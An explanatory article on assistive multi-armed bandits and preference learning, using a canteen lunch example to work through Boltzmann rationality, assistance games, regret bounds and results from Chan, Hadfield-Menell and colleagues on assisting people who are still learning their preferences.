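# Assisting people who are still learning what they want

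## Why a choice may not show a preference

Preference learning is the study of how to work out what people want from what they do. A film service tracks what a subscriber watches, a news site tracks which stories a reader opens, and a household robot could track how its owner arranges a room. The designers of such systems mostly rely on the inference that a person who keeps choosing something likes it. That inference doesn't hold when people choose things to find out whether they like them.

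*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot helping someone reorganise a desk. The person tries one layout after another to see what works. If the robot treats every layout as a settled choice, it will infer the wrong preferences and may restore a layout that the person tried and hated. A robot that allows for experimenting is more likely to infer the right ones. It could even suggest a layout that is better for the person's posture and that they would never have tried alone.

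Smaller choices raise the same difficulty. Suppose a canteen serves a curry and a noodle soup, and on Monday a new employee orders the curry. The order looks the same whether the employee knows both dishes and prefers the curry, knows both and prefers the soup but pressed the wrong button on the ordering screen, or has never eaten either. An assistant ordering Tuesday's lunch should repeat the curry for someone who prefers it and switch to soup for someone who pressed the wrong button. Soup is probably also right for someone who had tried neither dish, since Monday's lunch gave them some idea of the curry and none of the soup.

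### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Researchers in artificial intelligence usually write preferences down as a reward function, a rule that gives each action or outcome a number, higher for better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually settles on behaviour that brings high rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches a person in the morning. The robot can infer that the person wants coffee, and should then help the person get some without coming to want coffee itself.

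Behaviour alone never determines a person's reward function, because a function that gives every action the same value fits any behaviour. Inferring the reward function therefore also requires an assumption about how what people want leads to what they do. Early methods assumed that people always take the best action, but under that assumption a single mistake would rule out the true reward function. The usual assumption now is that people are noisily optimal, meaning that they know the best option and choose it most often, but make random mistakes.

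The standard way to write this down is the softmax or Boltzmann formula. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, slightly simplified, the probability that a person with reward function $r$ picks option $c$ is

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

where the sum runs over all the options and $\beta$, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better ones. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, the person comes closer to choosing the best option every time. With two options $a$ and $b$, only the gap between their rewards matters:

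$$P(a \mid r) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r(a) - r(b)))}$$

If the curry is worth 2 to the employee and the soup 1, the employee orders curry 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 95% of the time with $\beta = 3$. If the soup were worth 1.8, the employee would order curry only 55% of the time with $\beta = 1$, because people more often choose the option they like less when they like both almost equally.

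The assistant uses Bayes' rule with the formula to infer the employee's preference from their orders. Suppose it starts out treating the curry and the soup as equally likely to be better by 1. With $\beta = 1$, each curry order multiplies the odds in favour of curry by about 2.7, and each soup order divides them by the same amount. After three curry orders in a row, the odds are 20 to 1, and the assistant is 95% sure that the employee prefers curry.

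Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to many kinds of behaviour, including demonstrations, physical corrections of a robot's movement, and switching the robot off. They also note that it is common in psychology and economics. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it "the default model of stochastic choice" in reinforcement learning. The formula also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Pitis shows that it follows from a short list of axioms, one of which is that the odds between two options should not depend on what other options are available. He offers these axioms as rules for designing an agent and does not argue that people obey them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews similar justifications and still concludes that accurate inference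 about people needs richer models of how they fall short of the best choice.

The formula treats errors as independent slips around a ranking that the person already knows, which does not fit someone who is still learning. It therefore gives three curry orders the same weight in the employee's first week as in their third year. But in the first week, the employee may have ordered curry three times because the first plate was decent and the soup was a risk. Those orders are weak evidence of which dish the employee would prefer after eating both.

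Assuming that the person chooses more randomly does not help much either. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.2 reduces the assistant's confidence that the person prefers curry, after three curry orders, from 95% to 65%, but more curry orders will raise it again. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object that a fixed $\beta$ treats every departure from a person's preferences as uniform random noise. They lower $\beta$ for individual comparisons in which a language model detects a likely cognitive bias. This is sensible for people whose judgement is distorted, but it assumes, as Horter and colleagues state, an underlying true preference, which someone who has never tasted the soup cannot yet express.

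In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) state the objection most directly: "Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning or exploration." Their example is a film service whose user tries a range of genres before deciding that thrillers are the best. In one of their models, they keep the softmax formula but apply it to the user's current estimate of each reward, and assume that the estimate approaches the truth over time. Chan and colleagues call "inverse reinforcement learning" something of a misnomer, since the method assumes the person has already finished learning.

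### Assistance games

To help someone, an assistant has to act as well as infer a reward function, and the person may change their behaviour because the assistant is watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a model that covers both, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and which most later authors call an assistance game. In this game, a human and a robot play together. At the start, a quantity $\theta$ that describes what the human wants is chosen at random, and only the human sees it. At each step both act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward, which depends on $\theta$. This shared reward gives the robot a reason to find out what the human wants and the human a reason to show it.

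One example concerns office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human with $\theta = 0.52$ slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two of them, for a reward of 1.04. But a robot that takes this choice as a simple preference for paperclips will make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, the human's own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human can choose this better plan only because they know that $\theta$ is 0.52.

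Recent work still assumes that the person knows what they want. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant trained to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. The human player sees the plan of the house and the assistant has to infer it. With a simulated human, the assistant cut the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 200 to 158, while the pair finished more of the house. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) also uses a block-building task, and the objective is "known to the human". *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the preference differ from one round to the next, but the human observes the current preference before acting in every round and has to learn only how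 to coordinate with the assistant.

For a house with a plan, it is reasonable to assume that the human knows $\theta$, and doing so keeps the problem manageable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that under this assumption, the robot can plan well using only the current state of the world and its own beliefs about $\theta$. When the person is still learning, as Chan and colleagues point out, the assistant must also keep track of what the person has found out so far, which gives it much more to be uncertain about. The assumption is hardest to defend in matters of taste. In a later review of the work, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan writes that people often have access to their preferences only by experiencing them.

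### Learning by trying

The simplest model of someone who learns from experience is the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", without knowing which pays best. Each option, or arm, has a fixed average reward. In every round the learner picks one arm and receives a reward that varies by chance around that arm's average. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces research on the problem back to 1933. Applied to a person, the model assumes there is a stable preference to discover, so it leaves out the possibility that people form preferences as they choose.

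The learner sees only the reward of the option they choose. A diner who orders the curry doesn't find out how good today's soup is. This creates the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, which *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes as a balance between staying with the option that has given the highest rewards so far and trying others that might give higher rewards in future.

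Regret measures how well a learner handles the trade-off. It is the reward lost, summed over rounds, compared with always taking the best arm. If $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm, $\mu_k$ that of arm $k$, and $a_t$ the arm chosen in round $t$, then the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}) = \sum_{k} (\mu^* - \mu_k)\, N_k(T)$$

where $N_k(T)$ is the number of times the learner has chosen arm $k$. Suppose the employee enjoys the curry on 80% of days and the soup on 50%, and count an enjoyable lunch as 1 and a poor one as 0. Twenty soup orders in the first hundred lunches cost $20 \times 0.3 = 6$ enjoyable lunches, or 0.06 per lunch.

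A strategy is consistent if its average regret per round, $R(T)/T$, falls to zero over time. An employee who keeps ordering soup one day in five loses an average of 0.06 per lunch indefinitely, so their strategy is not consistent. If the soup orders thin out, so that there are only 30 in the first thousand lunches, the average loss is down to 0.009 and can keep falling. Consistency is a weak requirement because it doesn't limit how long the learning takes. Even a very good learner has some regret. Chan and colleagues cite the classic result that, for any strategy, there are bandits on which expected regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Some poor lunches are a necessary part of learning, and an assistant that treats them all as slips has misunderstood what the person is doing.

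A learning rule is the procedure by which a person turns past choices and rewards into the next choice. Researchers use a handful of simple ones as stand-ins for people:

- Greedy: choose the option with the highest average reward so far.
- Epsilon-greedy: do the same in most rounds, but with a small probability, epsilon, choose at random.
- Win-stay-lose-shift: repeat the last option if it paid off, and otherwise switch to another at random.
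- Thompson sampling: keep a range of plausible values for each option, draw one value at random from each range, and choose the option with the highest draw.
- Upper confidence bound: add to each option's average a bonus that is larger the less one has tried it, and choose the highest total.
- Gittins index: give each option a score that includes the value of what further trials might reveal, and choose the highest score, which is the best possible rule when there is no last round and later rewards count for steadily less.

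The greedy rule can fail badly, though it looks the most sensible of these. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains that the best option may do poorly on its first trial, and a greedy learner may then never return to it. In the canteen, an employee who tries each dish once has a 10% chance ($0.2 \times 0.5$) of a bad curry and a good soup. The curry's average then stays at 0 and the soup's stays above 0, so the employee always orders soup and gets 0.3 less per lunch, on average, than the curry would give. An assistant that applied the softmax formula to a hundred soup orders would be practically certain that the employee prefers soup. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the greedy strategy's failure to motivate deliberate exploration, and presents the upper confidence bound as a case of "optimism in the face of uncertainty".

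Deliberate exploration makes the choices harder to interpret in a different way. A soup order may mean only that the employee has not had much soup, if they follow the upper confidence bound, or that yesterday's curry was bad, if they follow win-stay-lose-shift. An assistant that sees the orders but not how much the employee enjoys the meals has to infer the reason for the order, and it has to bring lunch before it can be sure. If it brings the soup, the employee learns something, though the meal may be poor. If it brings curry because that is the usual order, it may spare the employee a poor meal or keep them from ever discovering that they like soup. Chan and colleagues built the assistive multi-armed bandit, a model in which the assistant can overrule each request, to study what an assistant should do with a request that may be an experiment.

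## The assistive multi-armed bandit, round by round

An assistive multi-armed bandit starts like an ordinary one. Chance sets the average reward of every arm, and nobody sees the result. But the person no longer pulls the arms directly. Each round has three steps:

1. The person requests an arm, $h_t$.
2. The assistant sees the request and executes an arm, $a_t$, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the assistant executed and receives its reward, $r_t$. The assistant does not see the reward.

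Chan and colleagues liken this to teleoperation, in which a person sends commands to a distant machine. They write the two parties' strategies as

$$h_t = H(a_1, r_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

$$a_t = A(h_1, a_1, \ldots, h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, h_t)$$

where $H$ is the person's learning rule and $A$ is the assistant's rule. Past rewards appear in the first formula and past requests in the second. The pair share one regret, $R(T)$, which is the same sum as for a single learner, with $a_t$ now standing for the arm the assistant executes.

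A bad request therefore does no harm if the assistant overrules it, and the person doesn't mind being overruled. In this model, someone who asks for soup and gets curry enjoys the curry as much as if they had ordered it, though real customers might not.

### A week of lunches

Suppose the canteen employee now orders through an assistant. They would enjoy the curry on 80% of days and the soup on 50%, but they have tried neither. They follow a greedy rule: request the dish with the higher average so far, count an untried dish as 0.5, and toss a coin if the two are level. The assistant knows the rule but not the averages. Here is one possible week, with 1 for a good lunch and 0 for a poor one:

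| Day | Request | Lunch | Reward (only the employee sees it) | Employee's record after lunch | What the assistant learns from the day's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Soup | Soup | 1 | Soup 1 of 1, curry untried | Nothing, because the employee tossed a coin |
| Tuesday | Soup | Curry | 1 | Soup 1 of 1, curry 1 of 1 | Monday's soup was good |
| Wednesday | Curry | Curry | 0 | Soup 1 of 1, curry 1 of 2 | Tuesday's curry was good |
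| Thursday | Soup | Soup | 0 | Soup 1 of 2, curry 1 of 2 | Wednesday's curry was poor, or it was good and the coin landed on soup |
| Friday | Curry | Curry | 1 | Soup 1 of 2, curry 2 of 3 | Wednesday's curry was good, or Thursday's soup was poor, or both |

The assistant has to infer rewards from requests. This works perfectly at first. If Monday's soup had been poor, its average would have been 0 and the employee would have asked for curry on Tuesday. By Friday morning, however, three histories fit the requests: Wednesday's curry and Thursday's soup were both poor, both were good, or only the curry was good. The first is what happened, but if the assistant started out treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each dish, Bayes' rule gives that history a probability of 20% and each of the others 40%.

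The assistant also controls which rewards the employee sees. Tuesday's lunch was the employee's first curry, and they had not asked for it. If the assistant had brought soup, the employee would have kept requesting soup at least until its average fell to 0.5. Until then, the assistant would have learned nothing about the curry, because the employee would not have tried it. By overruling the request, the assistant gave the employee new information, which the employee then passed on through Wednesday's request.

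The assistant can't know more about the arms than someone who saw the same rewards directly, however well it interprets the requests. Chan and colleagues remark that, from a certain perspective, improving on what the person could do alone looks "hopelessly difficult". The assistant can still help because people don't always make good use of what they know. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell explained that the person and the assistant start with similar information but differ in their ability to compute. The assistant can therefore help the person learn before it has learned what the person wants.

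Designers could also give the assistant more information. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) lets a robot see a label for the kind of reward the person received, but not how much the person valued it. In the canteen, the assistant might see whether the plate came back empty, half full or untouched. It would then have to learn how much the employee values each outcome, rather than inferring from requests alone how good each dish is. Koller and colleagues used this version to correct for a simulated person's excessive caution. When the riskier arm was better, the correction raised the average total reward over 300 rounds only from 82.0 to 84.1, compared with 100.4 for a learner without the bias.

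### Taking turns and acting first

Chan and colleagues also consider two other ways of dividing up the work. In one, the person and the assistant take turns choosing an arm, and each choice takes effect. This can be harder for the pair because the assistant has to act in early rounds, when it knows little, and the person has to act in late rounds, when they may still make random mistakes after the assistant has identified the best arm.

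In the other mode, called preemptive, the assistant moves first and either pulls an arm itself or lets the person pull one. It sees what the person would choose only when it lets them choose. It therefore has its own trade-off between exploration and exploitation, since it can either watch the person to learn more or act on what it has already learned. In both of these modes, the assistant cannot overrule the person's choice, so the person can no longer make a bad choice purely as a signal.

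The preemptive mode goes back to *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017), an undergraduate thesis that illustrates it with a game about tea and coffee. A person gets a reward of 1 from the drink they like and 0 from the other. Each morning, before the person wakes up, the robot can make tea, make coffee, or leave the person to make a drink, which lowers their reward by 0.1. If the person knows which drink they like, the robot should wait one day and then copy their choice.

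That policy fails if the person has tried neither drink, because the first choice is a guess. Half the time the guess would be wrong, and the robot would copy it every morning after that. Over fifteen days, the length of the games in the thesis, the person would average a total reward of 7.4, compared with 13.0 if the robot did nothing. The best policy is for the robot to make either drink on the first day, let the person choose on the second, and copy that choice from then on, for an average of 14.4. Nearly all of the improvement comes from copying the second choice instead of the first, since a robot that let the person choose on both days and then copied the second choice would average 14.3.

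In a variant of the game, making a drink carries no penalty, but the person is pessimistic and expects a reward of −1 from any drink they have not tried. Even the drink they don't like gives 0, which is more than the −1 they expect from the other, so they stay with whichever they try first. The robot has to make each drink once before the person's choice reveals which one they prefer, and waiting longer wouldn't help.

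### From cooperative reinforcement learning to bandits

Hadfield-Menell suggested the project in the summer of 2017, when Chan was an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. It began as a variant of the assistance game that Chan called cooperative reinforcement learning, in which neither player knows the reward function at the start, but the human sees the rewards as they come in. The original assistance game is a special case in which the human learns the whole reward function from the first reward.

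Cooperative reinforcement learning included bandits, but it also allowed for a world that changes as the two players act, so that a choice could affect which options are available later. Bandits were still a broad class, and the thesis suggests that they cover problems such as helping a customer order in a restaurant, helping an office worker learn new software, and choosing routes for a self-driving car together with a human controller.

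A conference rejected the first paper on this framework in 2018. The reviewers pointed out that the framework was very general but most of the experiments used bandits, and they asked what the practical lessons were and whether any theorems supported them. Chan and his colleagues then dropped everything except the bandits, which made theorems much easier to prove, and presented the result at a conference on human-robot interaction in March 2019.

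In the narrower model, today's lunch has no effect on tomorrow's menu, and a dish is equally good on a cold day and a hot one. Chan has since expressed mixed feelings about the change because it removed most of what had made the original framework interesting, and in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* he worries that the setting may be too simple to be interesting. The advantage of this simplicity is that all of the difficulty comes from the person's learning.

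### Beliefs about beliefs

Once the person's learning rule is fixed, finding the best rule for the assistant means solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the decision-maker can't see the full state, so it acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state. In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the only hidden quantity is $\theta$, which describes what the human wants. In the assistive bandit, $\theta$ stands for the reward distributions of the arms, and the person's memory of past rewards is also hidden, so the assistant's belief must also cover what the person currently believes about the arms.

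How much this adds depends on how much the person remembers. If every reward is 0 or 1, there are $2^{50}$ possible sequences of rewards over fifty rounds, or about $10^{15}$. Someone who keeps only a tally for each arm has roughly 33,000 possible memories if they tried four arms about equally often. Someone who follows win-stay-lose-shift needs to remember only the last arm and its reward, and the assistant already knows the arm. Chan suggests that human memory may be limited enough to keep the problem much smaller than the worst case.

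But the problem is hard even when the number of memories is modest, because the assistant has to plan ahead. Each arm it might execute changes both what the person will remember and what the assistant will learn from the next request. In the thesis, Chan tested a standard planning method that keeps a sample of possible hidden states and simulates the future from them. On a bandit with four arms and fifteen rounds, it helped one of five simulated learners and made the other four do worse. Both the thesis and the later paper relied mainly on a neural network trained over many simulated games. The network receives the requests and the executed arms and learns what to do without explicitly calculating beliefs. Chan conceded in a later review that this approach "completely sidesteps" the question of how to build a model of human learning into a practical algorithm.

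A good approximate solution can exist even when there are a large number of possibilities. Laidlaw and colleagues note that researchers generally consider exact planning under this kind of uncertainty intractable. Their Minecraft assistant still handled a vast number of possible houses by combining a search over future moves with a network that predicts rewards and the human's actions. But the human player already knew the plan, so the assistant did not have to track what the player had learned.

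Finding the best pair of strategies is even harder than finding the best response to a fixed learning rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could simplify that search because the human in their game has only one piece of private information, $\theta$, and has it from the start. A person who is still learning gains new private information with every reward. Without a limit on the person's memory, general methods take doubly exponential time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best pair's long-run reward, even when the person is fully informed.

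### Assisting someone who already knows

Chan and colleagues measure how much easier the problem is when the person has nothing left to learn. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the person requests each arm $i$ with a fixed probability $f_i$, independently in every round, and requests the best arm $j^*$ more often than any other. The assistant uses the most-frequent-choice rule, executing whichever arm the person has requested most often so far. The expected regret is then at most

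$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \le \sum_{i \ne j^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_{j^*}} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of rounds, $T$, so the total expected loss stays below the same limit however many rounds there are.

Suppose there are four dishes. The employee requests the best one 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, and each of the others is worse than the best by 0.3. Each inferior dish adds at most $0.3 / (\sqrt{0.7} - \sqrt{0.1})^2 \approx 1.1$ to the total loss, so the total is at most about 3.3. An assistant that followed every request would lose 0.09 per lunch on average and pass that total after 37 lunches. The most-frequent-choice rule does better because an inferior dish soon stops leading the count. The probability that a given inferior dish has at least as many requests as the best one is at most $e^{-0.27t}$ after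 $t$ rounds, or 7% after ten rounds and 0.4% after twenty. Adding up these probabilities over all rounds gives the bound.

The limit can be finite even if the employee requests the best dish less than half the time. If the employee asked for it 40% of the time and for each of the others 20% of the time, the limit would rise to about 26. In a review, Chan calls the proposition "rather trivial" and treats it mainly as a check that the model behaves sensibly.

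An ordinary bandit learner can't achieve a fixed limit of this kind. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a precise lower bound for arms that pay 0 or 1. It applies to any strategy that performs reasonably well on every such bandit, in the sense that its wrong choices grow more slowly than any power of the number of rounds. In the long run, the regret of such a strategy is at least about

$$\ln T \sum_{i \ne j^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i, \mu^*)}$$

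where the sum covers the inferior arms and $\mathrm{kl}$ measures how easily a learner can tell two success rates apart, with higher values meaning that fewer trials are enough. If one dish succeeds 80% of the time and three others 50%, this comes to about $4.0 \ln T$. Every tenfold increase in the number of lunches then adds roughly 9 to the loss.

The learner has to keep risking a bad lunch on dishes that look worse, because their poor results so far may be due to chance, and only further trials can rule that out. These trials can become rarer but can never stop. In Proposition 1, the employee already knows the dishes, so each new request gives the assistant more evidence about which one is best, whatever the assistant brings for lunch.

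The assistant loses this advantage when the employee is still learning. Together they form another bandit strategy, so the logarithmic lower bound applies to them too. The employee's requests also depend on which lunches the assistant has brought. If it never brings the curry, it can't learn from any number of requests whether the employee would like it.

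## When to follow the person's choices and when to explore for them

An assistant can follow a person's choices in two ways. It can copy each request, bringing an employee soup whenever they ask for soup. Or it can use the most-frequent-choice rule, bringing whichever dish the employee has requested most often so far, even when they ask for something else. On most days, the employee gets the same lunch under both rules. The rules differ when the employee asks for a dish they request less often. The most-frequent-choice rule then keeps them from trying it, and if they are still learning what they like, that dish might have changed their mind.

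### Copying requests and counting them

Copying the person's choices does no harm in the assistive bandit. If $a_t = h_t$ in every round, the employee eats what they would have eaten without an assistant, and the pair's regret equals the employee's own. As Chan and colleagues point out, a person whose regret grows only logarithmically therefore keeps that performance when the assistant copies them. But copying doesn't improve a poor learner's choices or correct anyone's slips. Suppose an employee knows both dishes, enjoys the curry on 80% of days and the soup on 50%, and presses the soup button by mistake on 5% of days. An assistant that copies them loses $0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.015$ good lunches per day for as long as it keeps copying.

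Counting gets rid of these slips. By Proposition 1, this employee would lose at most about half the value of a good lunch from it over a whole career.

Proposition 1 assumes that the person requests each arm with a fixed probability, which rules out learning. Proposition 3 drops this assumption and proves a weaker result, that the most-frequent-choice rule is consistent if the person's strategy requests the best arm most often. With probability 1, the best arm's count eventually overtakes all the others and stays ahead. From then on the assistant executes only the best arm, so regret stops growing and the average regret per round tends to zero. Thirty soup requests in the first weeks would delay the switch to curry but not prevent it.

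The condition is hard to check because a learner's requests depend on what the assistant brings. A learner who would come to prefer curry if left alone may never do so once the assistant starts overruling requests, so watching people without an assistant can't show that the rule is safe for them.

### How counting can stop a person from learning

Chan and colleagues prove that the most-frequent-choice rule can fail forever when the person is a greedy learner (Proposition 4). Their proof uses what they call a 1½-arm bandit, in which the person knows the average reward of one arm and has to learn the other's.

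In the canteen, suppose the employee has eaten the same soup for years and knows that they enjoy it half the time, but has never eaten the curry. They start out treating every success rate for the curry as equally likely. After $s$ good curries and $f$ poor ones, their estimate of its success rate is then

$$\frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2}$$

The estimate for the curry starts at 0.5, the same as for the soup, and the employee breaks the tie by asking for the dish they don't know. If the first curry is poor, the estimate drops to 1/3 and the employee goes back to asking for soup. The assistant has now counted one request for each dish. Suppose it breaks ties by following the latest request. It then brings soup.

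The proof has two steps. First, once the employee requests soup and the assistant brings soup, both will do the same in every later round. The employee learns nothing about the curry from eating soup, so a greedy employee asks for soup again, which puts soup further ahead in the count. Second, the pair has a positive chance of reaching this point. In this example the chance is at least 20%, because it happens whenever the first curry is poor. The expected loss is therefore at least $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$ per lunch in the long run, so the pair is not consistent.

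But a greedy learner can get stuck even without an assistant. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when this happens. Their central idea is the decoy, a possible but false set of rewards. The decoy's best arm is really an inferior one, and its reward is the same in the decoy as in reality. Here, a decoy would be a world in which the employee enjoys the soup on 50% of days and the curry on only 30%. An employee who eats only soup can't tell that world from the real one. If there is a decoy, a greedy learner who has tried each arm once has some chance, possibly a very small one, of choosing the decoy's best arm forever.

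Without a decoy, the greedy rule succeeds. If the employee knew that the two success rates add up to 130%, they could work out from the soup's 50% that the curry's is 80%, and they would not need to experiment. Slivkins and colleagues find that the greedy rule fails in most of the standard settings they examine. It can succeed when circumstances vary enough from round to round and affect the rewards in a simple, linear way.

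Proposition 4 therefore shows that the assistant fails to rescue a greedy learner, but not whether it makes the outcome worse. In the canteen example, it makes the outcome slightly better. A greedy employee choosing alone has a 25% chance of giving up on the curry for good, compared with about 21% when the assistant follows the most-frequent-choice rule. If the employee has asked for curry several times before a run of poor ones, the assistant keeps choosing it until they have asked for soup as often, and the extra curries may change their mind.

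An example with a learner who would not get stuck alone isolates the harm that the assistant can do. The example does not come from Chan and colleagues, though it uses their rule. The employee now follows the epsilon-greedy rule with epsilon at 0.1, and everything else is as before, including the poor first curry. The employee picks at random 10% of the time and is equally likely to pick either dish, so 5% of their requests are for the dish they currently rate lower.

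Without an assistant, the employee now eats curry about once in 20 lunches. They will favour it again once they have had as many good curries as poor ones, because they choose curry in a tie. Each new curry closes the gap by one with probability 0.8 and widens it by one with probability 0.2, for an average gain of 0.6, so catching up takes $1/0.6 \approx 1.7$ curries on average. At 20 lunches per curry, that is about 33 lunches, over which they miss out on roughly 9.5 good ones. They may relapse, but they eventually favour curry, and the loss settles at 0.015 per lunch from the occasional random soup.

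Under the most-frequent-choice rule, the count stands at one request for curry after the first day. The employee asks for soup on the second day with a probability of 0.95, which ties the count, and the assistant follows the latest request. On the third day they ask for soup again with a probability of 0.95, and soup takes the lead. The employee will now get another curry only if curry requests draw level. Since soup gets 19 of every 20 requests, the chance that this ever happens is 1 in 19. The probability that the employee never eats curry again is therefore

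$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times \frac{18}{19} = 0.855$$

The figure depends on how ties are broken. If ties went to the soup, it would be 90%. If they went to the curry, the employee would get a second curry the next day and would risk getting stuck only if that one was also poor, which has a 20% chance.

The employee in this position still experiments, asking for curry once in 20 lunches on average. But the assistant treats each request as a slip and brings soup, so the estimate for the curry stays at 1/3 and the loss stays at 0.3 per lunch. Over a working year of 250 lunches, that adds up to 75 good lunches lost.

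The same rule helps an employee whose first curry is good, because they will very probably go on favouring curry and the assistant will remove their random soups. But it can make a bad start permanent. Averaged over good and bad starts, the long-run loss is at least $0.2 \times 0.855 \times 0.3 \approx 0.05$ per lunch, more than three times what the employee would lose alone.

Watching for longer won't reveal the mistake. The stuck employee requests soup on 95% of days and curry on 5%, at random, and so does someone who knows both dishes, prefers soup and sometimes presses the wrong button. An assistant that assumes it is helping the second person becomes more confident with every lunch that the employee prefers soup. It can tell the two apart only by bringing a few good plates of curry and seeing how the person responds. Chan and colleagues describe a learner's errors as "stateful and self-reinforcing",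 whereas the usual models assume that errors are independent. In their simulations, ignoring learning was often worse than not helping at all.

### Trying every option, ever more rarely

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, considers a player who tosses one of two coins of unknown bias each round and wins a dollar for every head. Switching coins after each tail can cost the player up to 17.2 cents per toss in the long run, compared with always tossing the better coin. Robbins then gives a rule whose average loss falls to zero. The player fixes two non-overlapping lists of rounds in advance, with the listed rounds growing ever rarer. The player tosses coin A on rounds from the first list and coin B on rounds from the second, regardless of earlier results. In all other rounds, the player tosses the coin with the better average so far.

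An assistant can't apply this rule directly because it sees no rewards and has no averages to compare. In Proposition 2, Chan and colleagues use the person's requests instead. The assistant has a list of rounds $E_k$ for each arm $k$, and it executes

$$a_t = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } t \in E_k \\ i_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $i_t$ is the arm that the person has requested most often so far. Each list must go on forever while taking up a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. In the canteen, the assistant could bring curry on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and soup on the day after each of these. That fixes 19 of the first 100 lunches and 199 of the first 10,000.

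The result holds if the person is "noisily greedy", meaning they request the arm with the highest average so far more often than any other. Such a person may still choose badly, because they have seen too little or because they sometimes pick at random. The scheduled trials give them experience with every arm, and since the number of trials per arm grows without limit, the person's averages approach the true ones. At some point the best arm has the highest average and keeps it. The person requests it most often from then on, so its total number of requests eventually exceeds that of every other arm. The assistant then executes it in every round outside the lists, and the lists take up an ever smaller share of all rounds.

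An employee whose first curry was poor would get another on day 4. There is an 80% chance that it would be good, in which case the estimate would return to 0.5 and the employee would request curry again.

The table compares the average loss per lunch as the number of lunches grows without limit, with ties in the count going to the latest request:

| Employee | Copying | Most-frequent-choice rule | Scheduled trials, otherwise the most requested dish |
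|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both dishes, prefers curry, slips on 5% of days | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy learner whose first curry was poor | 0.015 | 0.3, with a probability of at least 85.5% | 0 |
| Greedy learner whose first curry was poor | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column don't show how long the repair may take. Suppose a learner asks for soup at about 95 of 100 lunches and then changes their mind. Soup is about 90 requests ahead, and each new lunch reduces that lead by 0.9 on average, so the assistant will keep bringing soup for about 100 more lunches. The repair takes even longer with a longer menu. Trying each of 50 dishes once takes ten working weeks, and one trial is little evidence about a dish that is good half the time.

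Spacing out the trials more quickly disturbs fewer lunches but can delay the correction of a wrong impression. If the assistant brought curry only on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with soup on a similar schedule, an employee who had a run of poor curries might wait years for enough good ones to correct the impression. Proposition 2 applies equally to both schedules because it doesn't guarantee any particular speed.

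The proposition also leaves out people who ask for things out of curiosity. Under the upper confidence bound rule, a person may request a dish mainly because they have rarely had it. If the assistant keeps refusing, the dish stays unfamiliar and the person keeps asking. The number of requests then reflects curiosity as well as liking, so the most requested dish may not be the one they have enjoyed most.

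### Explore, observe, exploit

The strategy in Proposition 2 spreads the trials over all time because it has to work for any number of rounds. An assistant that knows roughly how long it will help can do better by concentrating the trials at the start, when the person has the most time left to use what they learn.

Chan and colleagues saw this pattern in neural networks that they trained for the preemptive mode, in which the assistant acts first. The networks typically went through three stages:

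1. Explore: the assistant pulls the arms about equally often, which gives the person a good estimate of each.
2. Observe: it leaves the choice to the person and sees which arm they pick.
3. Exploit: for the remaining rounds, it pulls the arm that it has identified as the best.

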